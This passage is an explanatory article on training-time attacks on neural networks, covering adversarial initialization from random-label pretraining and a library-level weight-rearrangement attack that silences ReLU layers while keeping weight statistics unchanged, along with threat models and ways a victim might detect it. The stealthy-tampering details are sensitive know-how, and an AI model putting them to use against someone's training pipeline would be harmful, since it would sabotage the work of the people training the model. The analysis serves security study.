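# Attacks on neural network training through the weights, and how they differ from data poisoning

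## How a network is trained, and where an attacker can interfere

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, most of which are called weights. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. An attacker can corrupt the network by tampering with the examples or the weights. Tampering with the examples is called data poisoning, and it is the older and better studied method. Weight-based attacks leave the examples alone and change the parameters before or during training.

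The main early experiments on bad starting weights date from 2019. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, started image classifiers from weights learned in an earlier run on random labels. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, rearranged the ordinary random starting weights. In both cases, honest training on correctly labelled data then produced a poor model. Both groups call such starting weights adversarial initialization. How this can happen depends on the details of the training step.

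### The training step

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies an activation function f to each result, so its output is f(Wx + b). Each row of W holds the weights of one neuron. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication and addition.

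Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, and applies one rule:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × batch gradient

If a weight is 0.50, its batch gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.48. The next batch then updates it again. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used 50,000 training images, batches of 128 and 350 epochs, which is roughly 137,000 updates.

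SGD repeatedly adjusts the current weights to reduce the loss, rather than searching all possible networks. If it reaches nearby weights that fit the examples, the gradient shrinks and the weights mostly stop changing. The starting weights can therefore affect the result even when no one tampers with the later steps.

ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a neuron whose weighted sum is negative on some example outputs zero and gets no gradient from that example. If the sum is negative on every training example, the rule above leaves the neuron's weights unchanged, and the neuron keeps outputting zero unless changes in earlier layers shift its inputs. Grosse and colleagues exploit this by rearranging the network's weights.

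### Why the initial weights are random

If two neurons in one layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same output on every example and receive the same gradient, so they are still identical after the update. A layer of 500 such neurons is equivalent to a layer with one. Grosse, Trost and colleagues, in *Adversarial Initialization*, an earlier version of the 2019 work, give this as the reason initial weights must "break symmetries", meaning they must differ from neuron to neuron. The easy way to achieve this is to draw each weight independently at random.

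In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, a study of how attackers can exploit randomness in machine learning, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) list identical weights among an attacker's options and claim that they lead to equal gradients and no learning. The claim of no learning is slightly too strong, because identical neurons can still change together, and the network can learn whatever one neuron per layer can learn. A ReLU network nearly stops changing only if all its weights and biases start at zero, and then just the last layer's biases change.

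The size of the random weights matters too, because a signal is multiplied by weights at every layer. Weights that are too large make the signal and its gradient explode, and weights that are too small make them vanish. A common recipe, He (or Kaiming) initialization, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, n is 784 and a typical weight is about 0.05 in size. A careful user may check the mean and variance of the weights, but hardly anyone checks their order.

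### Ordinary training habits

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for examples not used in training, and is the figure people care about. Most practitioners add some or all of the following to the basic rule.

- Weight decay, also called L2 regularization, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, so every update also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero.
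- Data augmentation changes the training images at random each time they come up, for example by cropping or mirroring them, so that the network cannot simply memorise fixed pictures.
- Momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and moves along that sum. Pushes that agree from batch to batch build up, and random ones tend to cancel.

SGD without any of these is plain SGD ("vanilla" in the paper by Liu and colleagues), and SGD with all three is regularized SGD ("SOTA", for state of the art, in the paper). Test accuracy can differ considerably between them even when nobody has tampered with the run. Training ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from normal random weights, Liu and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy either way, but 84.8% test accuracy with plain SGD and 94.7% with augmentation and weight decay.

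Weight decay also shrinks the initial weights. With their learning rate of 0.1 and penalty of 0.0005, each update multiplies a weight by 0.99995 before the gradient is applied. Their schedule keeps this learning rate for 150 epochs, or about 58,600 updates. If no gradient counters the decay, a weight falls to around 5% of its initial value in that time, so an attacker who relies on initial weights has to account for this.

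### Overfitting, capacity loss and delay

A weight-based attack can do damage in three ways which are easy to confuse. Here are invented figures for a ten-class image task, where guessing would give 10%:

| Run | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Epochs to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 99% | 92% | 60 |
| Overfitting | 99% | 60% | 60 |
| Capacity loss | 52% | 50% | 60 |
| Slower training | 99% | 92% | 240 |

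In overfitting, the network fits its training examples well but learns little that carries over to new ones. In capacity loss, so few neurons can learn that the network cannot fit even the training examples. Slower training takes more time and computing power, but the final model is fine if the user waits. A user who gives up at epoch 60 may see 55% accuracy on both training and new examples and mistake the delay for capacity loss.

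The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Weight decay and augmentation are meant to reduce overfitting, and there is no general reason to expect them to reactivate a neuron that receives no gradient. A user with 52% training accuracy who adds more regularization may well make the problem worse.

The literature often doesn't distinguish these outcomes carefully. Overfitting is a loss of accuracy on the test examples, and Liu and colleagues measured losses of up to 40 percentage points. Yet Grosse and colleagues distinguish their attack from Liu's on the ground that "the damage of decreased accuracy is more severe than overfitting". The two results differ in training accuracy. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, it still reached 100% in nearly all cases, as quickly as from a normal start, so the network overfitted without capacity loss or delay. Grosse and colleagues mainly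 plot the best test accuracy and the epoch at which it occurred, and a test accuracy of 50% is compatible with either of the middle rows of the table. The case for calling their result capacity loss rests mostly on the mechanism, silent neurons, which is good evidence but less direct than a training curve.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and threat models

In data poisoning, the attacker changes or adds training examples to harm or steer the trained model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides these attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, aims to cause errors on all inputs. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on a few chosen inputs while the model works as usual on the rest.

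The remaining category is the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a street-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except those with a certain small sticker, which it classifies as speed limit signs. An attacker can cause this through data poisoning, by putting the sticker on some training images and labelling them "speed limit". Data poisoning is only one way to create a backdoor, since someone who can write to the weights can plant one there.

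Official terminology divides these attacks differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for every attack on the training stage and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Its fuller account of model poisoning, however, refers to modifying the trained model. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise class parameter tampering under "model attacks", which they say typically target trained models. Bad initial weights fit poorly into either scheme because there is no trained model to modify at initialization. The nearest entry in NIST's list of attacker capabilities is probably control of the source code, which covers the random number generator and third-party libraries.

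Whether an attack is a serious danger depends on its threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can access. In the threat model given by Grosse and colleagues, Alice wants to train a classifier, and Eve wants to lower its accuracy or slow its training without Alice noticing. Eve can alter the software library Alice uses, either by breaking into her computer or by publishing a doctored version online. She does not know Alice's task or data, but she can see the shapes of the weight matrices through the library. Alice monitors the loss and the mean and variance of the weights. She will look for a fault if training fails completely, so Eve has to leave the classifier more accurate than guessing.

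The threat model works because the task is new. Alice has no good estimate of the accuracy she should get, so if she sees 50%, she may conclude that the problem is hard. If she got the same result on a well-known benchmark, where the expected score for a given network is roughly known, she would look for a bug.

### Along the pipeline

The first place an attacker can interfere is the data. Datasets often come from web scraping, public collections or outside vendors, and an attacker who can add to these sources controls some fraction of the examples. The attacker may not control the labels. In clean-label poisoning, someone else assigns them, and the attacker can alter only the images. The attacker never changes the weights directly, so the bad examples affect them only through their gradients, which compete with those of all the good examples.

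Prabhu and colleagues trace the random numbers used throughout training. These numbers determine how the data is split into training and test sets, which examples go in each batch, how augmentation crops and flips images, what the initial weights are, and which neurons are switched off at each step by dropout, a regularization method. A computer generates them with a fixed procedure that starts from a single value, the seed. Someone who knows the seed and the procedure can compute the entire sequence in advance. Someone who chooses the seed can select only from a limited set of sequences, but an attacker who replaces the generator has far more freedom. That attacker can change what SGD does without altering any training example, for instance by serving the same images in a harmful order. Of the points in the pipeline where an attacker can interfere, random number generation is the hardest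 to assign to either data or weights.

If Eve attacks the initial weights, she can set every parameter, but only once. She needs no access to the data, and no access to the machine after the first step. But Alice's thousands of later updates, with weight decay and data augmentation, may undo Eve's changes.

An attacker can interfere during training by controlling the weight updates. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send weight changes to a server, which combines them into a common model. A dishonest participant can send any values in every round it joins, and those values need not come from poisoned examples. The server combines them with the other participants' changes, which dilutes their effect. Faulty or tampered hardware can also alter the update directly, because it computes the quantity that SGD subtracts from the weights.

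Long training runs also save their weights to disk and resume from the file. An attacker who can write to that file, or to the memory that holds the weights, can change all the parameters when they already contain what the network has learned. This attacker can read the trained weights before changing them, and so knows much more than Eve, who saw only the shapes of matrices.

The last point where an attacker can interfere is the released model. Many users download pre-trained weights and fine-tune them, which means training them further on their own task. Others outsource all of the training to another firm. Either way, a stranger may have set every weight. Cinà and colleagues note that a customer who outsources training can test the delivered model and would reject one with plainly poor accuracy. A backdoor works better for the attacker here because ordinary test examples do not trigger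 it. Fine-tuning gives the attacker another opening, because a test on delivery measures how the weights perform now, not how they will respond to further training.

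## Starting weights trained on random labels (2016 to 2020)

Researchers first found bad starting weights while studying why large networks usually don't overfit, a question unrelated to security. These networks have many more weights than training examples, so by the standards of classical statistics they should overfit badly. Researchers looked for conditions under which they do, and found that one was a first round of training on random labels.

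### Memorizing random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the label of every training image with a class drawn at random and trained several standard image classifiers. Such labels have no relation to the images, so learning them doesn't help a network classify new ones. The networks fit the random labels anyway, though the researchers had expected training to fail or at least slow down substantially. On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy and 9.8% test accuracy, about the same as guessing. The other networks all exceeded 99% training accuracy. The researchers kept their usual training settings, and fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000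 classes, a larger Inception network memorized 95.2% of its random labels.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also proved that a network with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons and 2n + d weights can give any outputs to n different images of d numbers each. All the hidden neurons share the same d input weights, which reduce each image to a single number. With the images sorted by that number, the biases can be chosen so that the lowest image activates only the first neuron, the next image activates the first two, and so on. The first output weight can then give the lowest image its required output, the second can correct the next image without affecting the lowest one, and so on for the rest. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this takes about 103,000 weights, while the small Inception network tested in the paper had 1.65 million.

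*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result was awkward for classical theory. A network trained on random labels is bound to do badly on new images. If networks could represent only simple patterns, they would also have done badly on the randomly labelled training images. They did well on those, so networks are not restricted to simple patterns, and something else must explain their good performance on real data.

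Regularization was the obvious explanation for why networks do well on test data, so Zhang and colleagues trained on the true labels without it. Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell further, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. They concluded that regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for keeping test error low. However, all these networks started from ordinary random weights.

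Their analysis of a linear model suggests that the starting weights could matter a good deal. Each SGD update adds a multiple of some training example to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a combination of the training examples, and if SGD fits the data exactly, it ends at the smallest weights that do so. If the weights start elsewhere, SGD never changes any part of them that is at right angles to all the training examples, whatever the labels are. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a hint of how badly chosen starting weights might affect them.

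### Weights built to overfit

A network trained on random labels does badly on new images because its labels were wrong, but a network can also fit every correct label and still do badly. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) produces such networks by training on the normal training set together with an "attack" set in which every label is deliberately wrong. The network can memorize both sets, so it ends up with weights that fit the real training set but perform very poorly on the test set. The attack set was needed because training on the real data alone, from random weights, always led to good solutions.

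*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) uses much the same method, with a "poison factor" that sets the share of extra examples in each batch. It searched near the path of ordinary training and found bad solutions everywhere.

The most drastic version is by Merkulov and Oseledets (2019), in *Empirical Study of Extreme Overfitting Points of Neural Networks*. They gave the test images wrong labels and repeated them until they roughly matched the training set in number. For CIFAR-10, their formula gives six copies of the 10,000 test images, so the network trains on 60,000 wrongly labeled examples alongside 50,000 correct ones. The resulting networks had close to 100% training accuracy and almost zero test accuracy, far worse than guessing. Weight decay did not prevent this. The networks would probably do better on images they had never seen, because they had memorized wrong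 answers for the same images used to test them.

Merkulov and Oseledets then asked whether such weights would trap later training, and report that SGD started from them usually reached an ordinary, good solution. They give no accuracy figures for these restarts. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) remark in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that ordinary SGD stays stuck if it starts at any poor global minimum, meaning a point where the training loss is as low as it can go. The two statements seem to conflict, but they can both be true. With squared error, a loss of exactly zero on every example makes every batch gradient zero, so the weights don't change. Networks trained as classifiers stop slightly short of zero loss, and the small gradients that remain may be enough to move the weights away from the poor solution.

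Two findings may explain why ordinary training misses these solutions. Merkulov and Oseledets found them further from the random starting point than normal solutions, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that they typically occupy much less volume in the space of possible weights, which would make them hard to reach by chance. An attacker doesn't need to rely on chance, but these constructions are awkward to use in an attack because they require correctly labelled training data and the bad weights are already a finished model. If the victim's training then moves away from those weights, as it usually did for Merkulov and Oseledets, the attacker gains nothing.

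### A bad start without the correct labels

Liu and colleagues asked whether SGD can reach a bad solution by itself. They point out that it trivially can if it starts at one, so they required the starting weights to come from the training images alone, without the correct labels. SGD then has to do all the fitting to the correct labels, and it could in principle end anywhere.

Their first demonstration is small enough to draw. The data are points in a plane, in two well-separated round clusters of 50 points each, and the network has to say which cluster a point belongs to. It has two layers with 100 ReLU neurons in each. Liu and colleagues trained it with batches of ten until it classified all 100 points correctly, under four conditions:

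1. With correct labels and random starting weights, the network drew a simple boundary through the gap, about as far from both clusters as possible.
2. With random labels and random starting weights, it drew an extremely convoluted boundary that passed very close to many points.
3. With correct labels, starting from the weights learned on random labels, it again classified every point correctly, but the boundary kept an unnatural shape and still ran close to some of the points.
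4. With correct labels and the same bad start, but with data augmentation, weight decay and momentum, it went back to a simple boundary in the middle of the gap. The augmentation here consisted of copying each point twice and adding a little random noise.

The third condition matters most because SGD changed the convoluted boundary only enough to classify every training point correctly, even though a straight line could separate the clusters.

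For real images, Liu and colleagues strengthened the random-label step. Their Algorithm 1 takes a training set, a number of copies R and a percentage N, and works as follows:

1. Make R copies of each training image.
2. In each copy, choose N% of the pixels at random and set them to zero.
3. Give each copy its own random label, ignoring the labels of the other copies.
4. Put all the copies into a new training set, which is R times as large as the original.
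5. Train the network on this set with plain SGD, starting from ordinary random weights, until it reaches 100% training accuracy, and save the weights.

Training on random labels continues until the network reaches 100% accuracy or, for some architectures that couldn't get there, the highest accuracy the network can reach. The saved weights are the adversarial initialization. The user then loads them and trains on the original images with their correct labels.

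Copying makes the memorization task much harder. Two copies of one photograph of a cat might carry the labels "truck" and "frog" and differ only in which pixels are missing. The network can match both labels only if its answer depends on which pixels are missing. Data augmentation instead trains the network to ignore such changes, because all the altered copies of a cat keep the label "cat".

The published code differs slightly from the description in that it zeroes only one of the three colour channels of each chosen pixel, which leaves coloured specks instead of black ones. Bruno Gomes Coelho and four co-workers noticed this when they rebuilt part of Liu and colleagues' work for a 2021 reproducibility challenge. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the algorithm only needs the copies to differ slightly.

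### The drop in test accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained four image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on each of four datasets, and ran every combination five times with different random seeds. The datasets were CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes; CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, with 90,000 training images; and Restricted ImageNet, which has about 123,000 training images that they reduced to 32 × 32 pixels to save time.

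With plain SGD, test accuracy levelled off much lower from the bad start than from a random start. The largest drop, about 40 points, was on CIFAR-100. DenseNet40's accuracy fell comparatively little.

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they also tried every combination of the three additions that separate plain SGD from regularized SGD. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in all sixteen cases, so the cases differ only in test accuracy. The gaps in the last column were calculated from unrounded figures.

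| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
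| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

Adding any one technique removes most of the damage. Augmentation alone and weight decay alone each leave a gap of about four points compared with a random start, though the weight-decay result varied considerably between runs, with a spread of 3.7 points. Momentum alone leaves a gap of 0.2 points, which is about the size of the ordinary variation between runs and smaller than the gap left by augmentation and momentum together. Liu and colleagues summarize the table by saying that one technique isn't quite enough to match a random start and that two are, but for this network and dataset, momentum, a very common setting, was enough by itself.

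The table also shows that Zhang's finding that networks do well without regularization depends on the starting weights. All three additions together improve the result by 10.5 points from random weights and by 39.3 points from the bad start. Plain SGD does reasonably well on its own only from a decent start, which random initialization normally provides.

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pixels zeroed, plain SGD did worse as the number of copies, R, rose. Most of the harm came from the first few copies. Regularized SGD reached essentially the same accuracy at every R that Liu and colleagues tried. They wanted to test higher values, but the time needed to prepare the bad starting weights grows in proportion to R, because the network has to memorize more images.

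They also checked whether the damaged networks have a convoluted boundary like the one in the toy example. The boundary of a real image classifier can't be drawn, so they tested how near it runs to the images. They altered each image very slightly in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and counted how many predictions changed. On all four datasets, more predictions changed for ResNet50 networks trained with plain SGD from the bad start than for those trained from a random start, as expected if the boundary still ran close to many images.

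Coelho's team confirmed the central result of Liu and colleagues with new code, in a different library, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. This is useful because libraries differ in how they draw initial weights, and a result about initialization could easily depend on such details. The team tested only plain SGD and the full combination, so only the original experiments support the six rows in between. They also objected to the word "global" in the title. A network with 100% training accuracy can still lower its loss by making more confident predictions, so nobody has shown that these solutions have the lowest possible loss. The objection is fair, but it matters little to a user whose network has 100% training accuracy and 56% test accuracy.

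One reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues pointed out that an earlier memo by Liao and others had already trained networks on random labels and then on true ones, and found that test accuracy varied with the share of random labels. The reviewer also complained that Liu and colleagues had tested only one set of training settings, and suggested that a larger learning rate might let plain SGD recover from the bad starting weights without regularization.

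The momentum row makes this suggestion hard to rule out. At the usual momentum setting of 0.9, gradients that point the same way add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times a single gradient, so switching on momentum without lowering the learning rate also makes steps up to ten times larger. The paper does not include a run of plain SGD with ten times the learning rate, which would have helped to separate the effect of momentum from that of larger steps.

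### How far the weights moved

Liu and colleagues explain the recovery by saying that regularized SGD travels far from the bad start, whereas plain SGD stays close to it. Their evidence is a measure of distance between two sets of weights:

d(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖

Here ‖W‖ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, which measures their overall size. W₁ is the starting point and W₂ is the end point. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved a distance of 0.207 from the bad start, while regularized SGD moved 12.4, about 60 times as far.

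The measure divides by the size of the *final* weights, which regularized SGD makes small, so it inflates the distance. If a network's only weight starts at 10 and ends at 1, it moves by 9, and dividing by 1 gives a distance of 9. If it goes from 10 to 19 instead, it also moves by 9, but dividing by 19 gives a distance of about 0.47.

The distance from the bad start to the final weights was 12.4 times the norm of the final weights. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the bad start was therefore between 11.4 and 13.4 times the final norm, so regularized SGD shrank the weights to between 7% and 9% of their original size. Weight decay is easily strong enough to do this over a training run of that length. Dividing every weight by 13.4, with no other change, would produce a distance of exactly 12.4 times the final norm.

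A fairer comparison divides both movements by the size of the bad starting weights, which is the same for both methods. By this measure, plain SGD moved between 0.17 and 0.26 times that size, and regularized SGD between 0.93 and 1.09 times. Regularized SGD therefore moved roughly four to six times as far, rather than 60 times, which is still consistent with the explanation given by Liu and colleagues. Part of the remaining difference is due to the weights shrinking. The most extreme value they report, 83 for VGG16 on Restricted ImageNet, implies that the starting weights were at least 82 times the size of the final weights.

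Shrinking a network's weights does not necessarily change its outputs. ResNet18 and many similar networks use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance. If all the weights feeding into this step are halved, the rescaling cancels the change. The network does learn differently, however, because an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. This is probably why the meta-review of the paper by Liu and colleagues asked them to clarify or test whether weight decay was trading off with the learning rate in networks with batch normalization. It also recommended weakening "is stronger" to "can be stronger" in the claim comparing explicit regularization with the natural tendencies of SGD.

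Liu and colleagues' related claim that bad weights lie close to almost any starting point has the same weakness. They based it on finding that the distance from random weights was about 0.9 both to a good plain-SGD solution and to the bad start. But their measure is near 1 whenever the final weights are much larger than the starting weights, however far apart the two are. The two values of 0.9 could therefore represent very different distances, and they don't contradict the finding by Merkulov and Oseledets that their bad solutions lay further out than normal ones.

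Other measurements of weight size in the paper are less certain. Coelho's team measured norms of around 10⁵ for ResNet18, while the plot published by Liu and colleagues shows values around 10⁵⁰. The team found the same general trend but could not explain the difference in scale, and their results for two related measures did not match the published ones. These discrepancies do not affect the accuracy results.

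The DenseNet40 results give some support to the idea that networks lose test accuracy because their weights stay near the bad start. Plain SGD moved DenseNet40's weights by 0.35 to 0.54, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.16 to 0.26 for the other three networks, and DenseNet40 lost less test accuracy. These runs didn't use weight decay, so shrinkage is less of a concern. But DenseNet40 is only one of four architectures, and it could differ for other reasons.

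### What an attacker would need

Liu and colleagues presented their work as showing that regularization helps SGD search for good solutions, not as an attack. They use "adversarial" to mean a starting point that is hard for SGD. They describe no victim, do not try to hide the weights and do not discuss how anyone would deliver them. Grosse and colleagues treated the result as an attack and compared it with their own. The threat model below therefore describes what someone would need in order to use the result as an attack.

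The attacker needs the victim's training images but not the labels. Images from a well-known public dataset are easy to get, but the requirement is a serious obstacle when the data is private. Eve sees only the shapes of the weight matrices, so she could not run Algorithm 1.

The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker can use similar images instead of the victim's own. In the experiments in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), VGG16 networks first learned random labels on some CIFAR-10 images and then trained on different CIFAR-10 images with correct labels. The first stage sometimes hurt the later training and sometimes helped it, so an attacker who uses similar images might speed up the victim's training. A later workshop abstract, *Learning from setbacks*, notes that these benefits conflict with the harm found by Liu and colleagues, and raises the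 question of when the harm occurs.

The attacker also has to know the architecture and train the network on R copies of the dataset. This produces a specific set of weights, about 11 million numbers for ResNet18. A random number generator with a few altered lines could not generate them on its own, so the attacker would have to ship the whole file of weights, for example inside a doctored software library, or offer it openly as helpful pre-trained weights.

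A victim who inspects the weights has a good chance of noticing the attack. The distances reported for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 imply that the norm of the bad start is roughly 2.3 to 4.6 times that of ordinary random weights. The average squared weight is then about 5 to 21 times its normal value, which a simple variance check would catch. The attacker could divide the weights by a constant to restore their normal size, and batch normalization would cancel most of the effect on the network's outputs. But in layers followed by batch normalization, shrinking the weights to a third of their size makes each update about nine times as large relative to the weights. These larger updates could let SGD escape the bad start, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

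The first loss value is another likely sign of the attack. A ten-class network that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of about 2.3. A network that has memorized random labels tends to assign high probability to wrong classes, so its loss on the correct labels would probably start much higher. A victim who believes the weights are random would have reason to be suspicious, but one who believes they were trained on another task might not.

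Finally, the victim has to train with plain SGD, which limits the danger more than any other requirement. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the attack lowers test accuracy by 28.8 points when the victim uses no momentum, augmentation or weight decay. The loss is only 0.2 points with momentum alone, and about four points with augmentation alone or weight decay alone. Even without an attack, training without any of the three lowers test accuracy by more than ten points compared with normal practice.

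## Rearranging the initial weights (2019 to 2020)

The random-label method needs the victim's training images and a file of millions of specially trained numbers. In Saarbrücken, Grosse, Thomas Trost, Marius Mosbach, Michael Backes and Dietrich Klakow found an attack that needs neither. The computer still draws the initial weights at random, but the attacker then moves them to different places in the weight matrices by altering a few lines of code.

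The Saarbrücken group released the first version of its paper in February 2019, before the paper by Liu and colleagues, and called its threat model new. The conference paper that followed, *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), opens by describing a recent "weight-based attack" that induces overfitting, a reference to Liu's result, and then claims that "the threat is broader". Someone who reads only the conference paper could easily get the order wrong and think that the rearrangement attack grew out of Liu's work, which wasn't presented as an attack.

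Grosse gives a different history in her doctoral dissertation, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?* (2020). She first silenced neurons with a general-purpose numerical optimizer. Trost then found that reordering the weights was enough, and worked out the statistics. Mosbach later added the shift, which lets the attacker choose how much of the network stays active.

### The altered library

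In the group's threat model, Eve has replaced the initialization routine in the software library that Alice uses. Whenever Alice creates a layer, the routine receives the shape of a weight matrix and returns a matrix of that shape filled with random numbers. Eve's version rearranges the numbers before returning the matrix. She doesn't see Alice's data, but she can usually infer which layer feeds into which from the order in which the library creates the matrices. A tamper-proof random number generator would not stop her, because she rearranges the numbers after they are generated.

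Grosse and colleagues considered several cruder attacks and rejected them as too easy to notice. If Eve shrank or enlarged all the weights, basic statistics would show it. If she created smaller matrices than Alice had asked for, Alice would find out when she saved or inspected the model. Eve could secretly lower the learning rate, but Alice normally tries several and would probably notice the problem. These attacks can still do harm. In one test, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 slowed training and lowered accuracy.

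Rearranging has the advantage of leaving the mean, variance and histogram of the weights exactly as they were, because every weight stays in its matrix and keeps its value.

### How two layers silence each other

The attack depends on the signs of the weights. For example, a network could have two inputs, both equal to 1, and two layers of two ReLU neurons each, with no biases. Each layer has the weights 2, −1, −2 and 1. The table shows each neuron's two weights and its output, first with the weights in an ordinary order and then in Eve's order.

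| Neuron | Ordinary order | Output | Eve's order | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 2, −1 | 1 | −2, −1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, second | −2, 1 | 0 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Layer 2, first | 2, −1 | 2 | 1, −2 | 0 |
| Layer 2, second | −2, 1 | 0 | 2, −1 | 0 |

In Eve's order, the first neuron of layer 1 has only negative weights and outputs zero. The second has only positive weights and outputs 3. Each neuron in layer 2 multiplies the zero by a positive weight and the 3 by a negative weight, so its sum is negative and it outputs zero. Layer 2 also outputs zeros for any other pair of positive inputs.

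For a larger network, Eve splits the first matrix into the lower and upper halves of its values. Since the weights are spread evenly around zero, the lower half consists of practically all the negative ones. She puts these in the upper rows, which silences half the neurons as long as the inputs are not negative, as is the case for pixel values between 0 and 1. The remaining neurons have only positive weights and are always active. She then sorts the second matrix by columns, so that positive weights connect to the silent neurons and negative weights to the active ones. The order within each block stays random.

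The whole second layer now outputs zero on every image, and SGD cannot repair it. The gradient for a weight is the product of three numbers: the weight's input, the slope of the neuron's activation function, and an error signal from later layers. For weights leading into the second layer, the slope is zero. For weights leading out of it, the input is zero. The first layer gets no error signal, which would have to pass through the second layer. Only biases after the second layer can still change, so the network can learn how common each class is but not how to tell images apart.

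*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines a dead neuron as one that outputs zero for every possible input, a dead layer as one that contains only dead neurons, and a dead network as one with at least one dead layer.

If Alice does find silent neurons, she has an innocent explanation for them, because they are also common in networks that nobody has attacked. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained two common types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that neurons in layers without skip connections (which carry a signal around one or more layers) were generally active less than half the time. An entire network can also start out dead by chance. *Farkas layers* (2019), summarizing earlier work on these "born dead" networks, reports that the probability of this approaches one as the number of layers grows.

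However, *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that ordinary silent neurons rarely stay silent throughout training. Changes in earlier layers can revive them, but Eve's arrangement cuts off those layers as well.

### How far below zero the sums lie

Grosse and colleagues estimated how reliably the first matrix silences its neurons. Suppose that the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that each neuron has n inputs with mean μₓ and standard deviation σₓ. If Eve splits the weights half and half, the block with the lower values has

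block mean = −σ√(2/π) ≈ −0.80σ

block variance = σ²(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.36σ²

A neuron in this block adds up n products of a weight and an input. If its bias is zero and all the numbers are independent, its sum has

mean = −0.80 n σ μₓ

variance = n σ² (σₓ² + 0.36 μₓ²)

When the standard deviation of the inputs equals their mean (σₓ = μₓ), the standard deviation of the sum is about 1.17 √n σ μₓ, and the mean of the sum is about 0.68 √n standard deviations below zero. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784, so the mean is about 19 standard deviations below zero and the neuron is practically never active.

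This result is obvious when the bias is zero and no inputs are negative, because a sum of negative terms is negative. The formulas are more useful for judging what could hinder Eve.

A positive bias could outweigh the negative weights, but it would have to be large. The experiments used a bias of 0.1 in the fully connected networks, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. With He initialization and n = 784, σ is about 0.05 and the average weight in the negative block is about −0.04. A bias of 0.1 outweighs these weights only if the total brightness of the image is less than that of about two and a half white pixels.

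Small networks are harder to silence reliably because the distance from zero shrinks in proportion to √n. For a credit-approval dataset with 14 features, that distance is only 2.6 standard deviations.

The derivation assumes positive inputs, although the conference abstract states that the attack "does not depend on the data". Many users subtract the average from their images before training, which makes μₓ zero. The mean of the sum is then zero too, and a neuron with only negative weights becomes active whenever an image is darker than average. Even if μₓ is a tenth of the inputs' spread, the mean of the sum for n = 784 is only about 2.2 standard deviations below zero. Deeper networks are still exposed, because ReLU outputs are never negative and the third and fourth matrices form another pair of the same kind. But a network with two hidden layers and centred inputs would probably avoid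 the worst damage.

### Leaving some neurons alive

Alice would look for a bug if the network learned nothing, so Eve has to leave part of it working. The group devised two ways to do this, the soft knockout and the shift.

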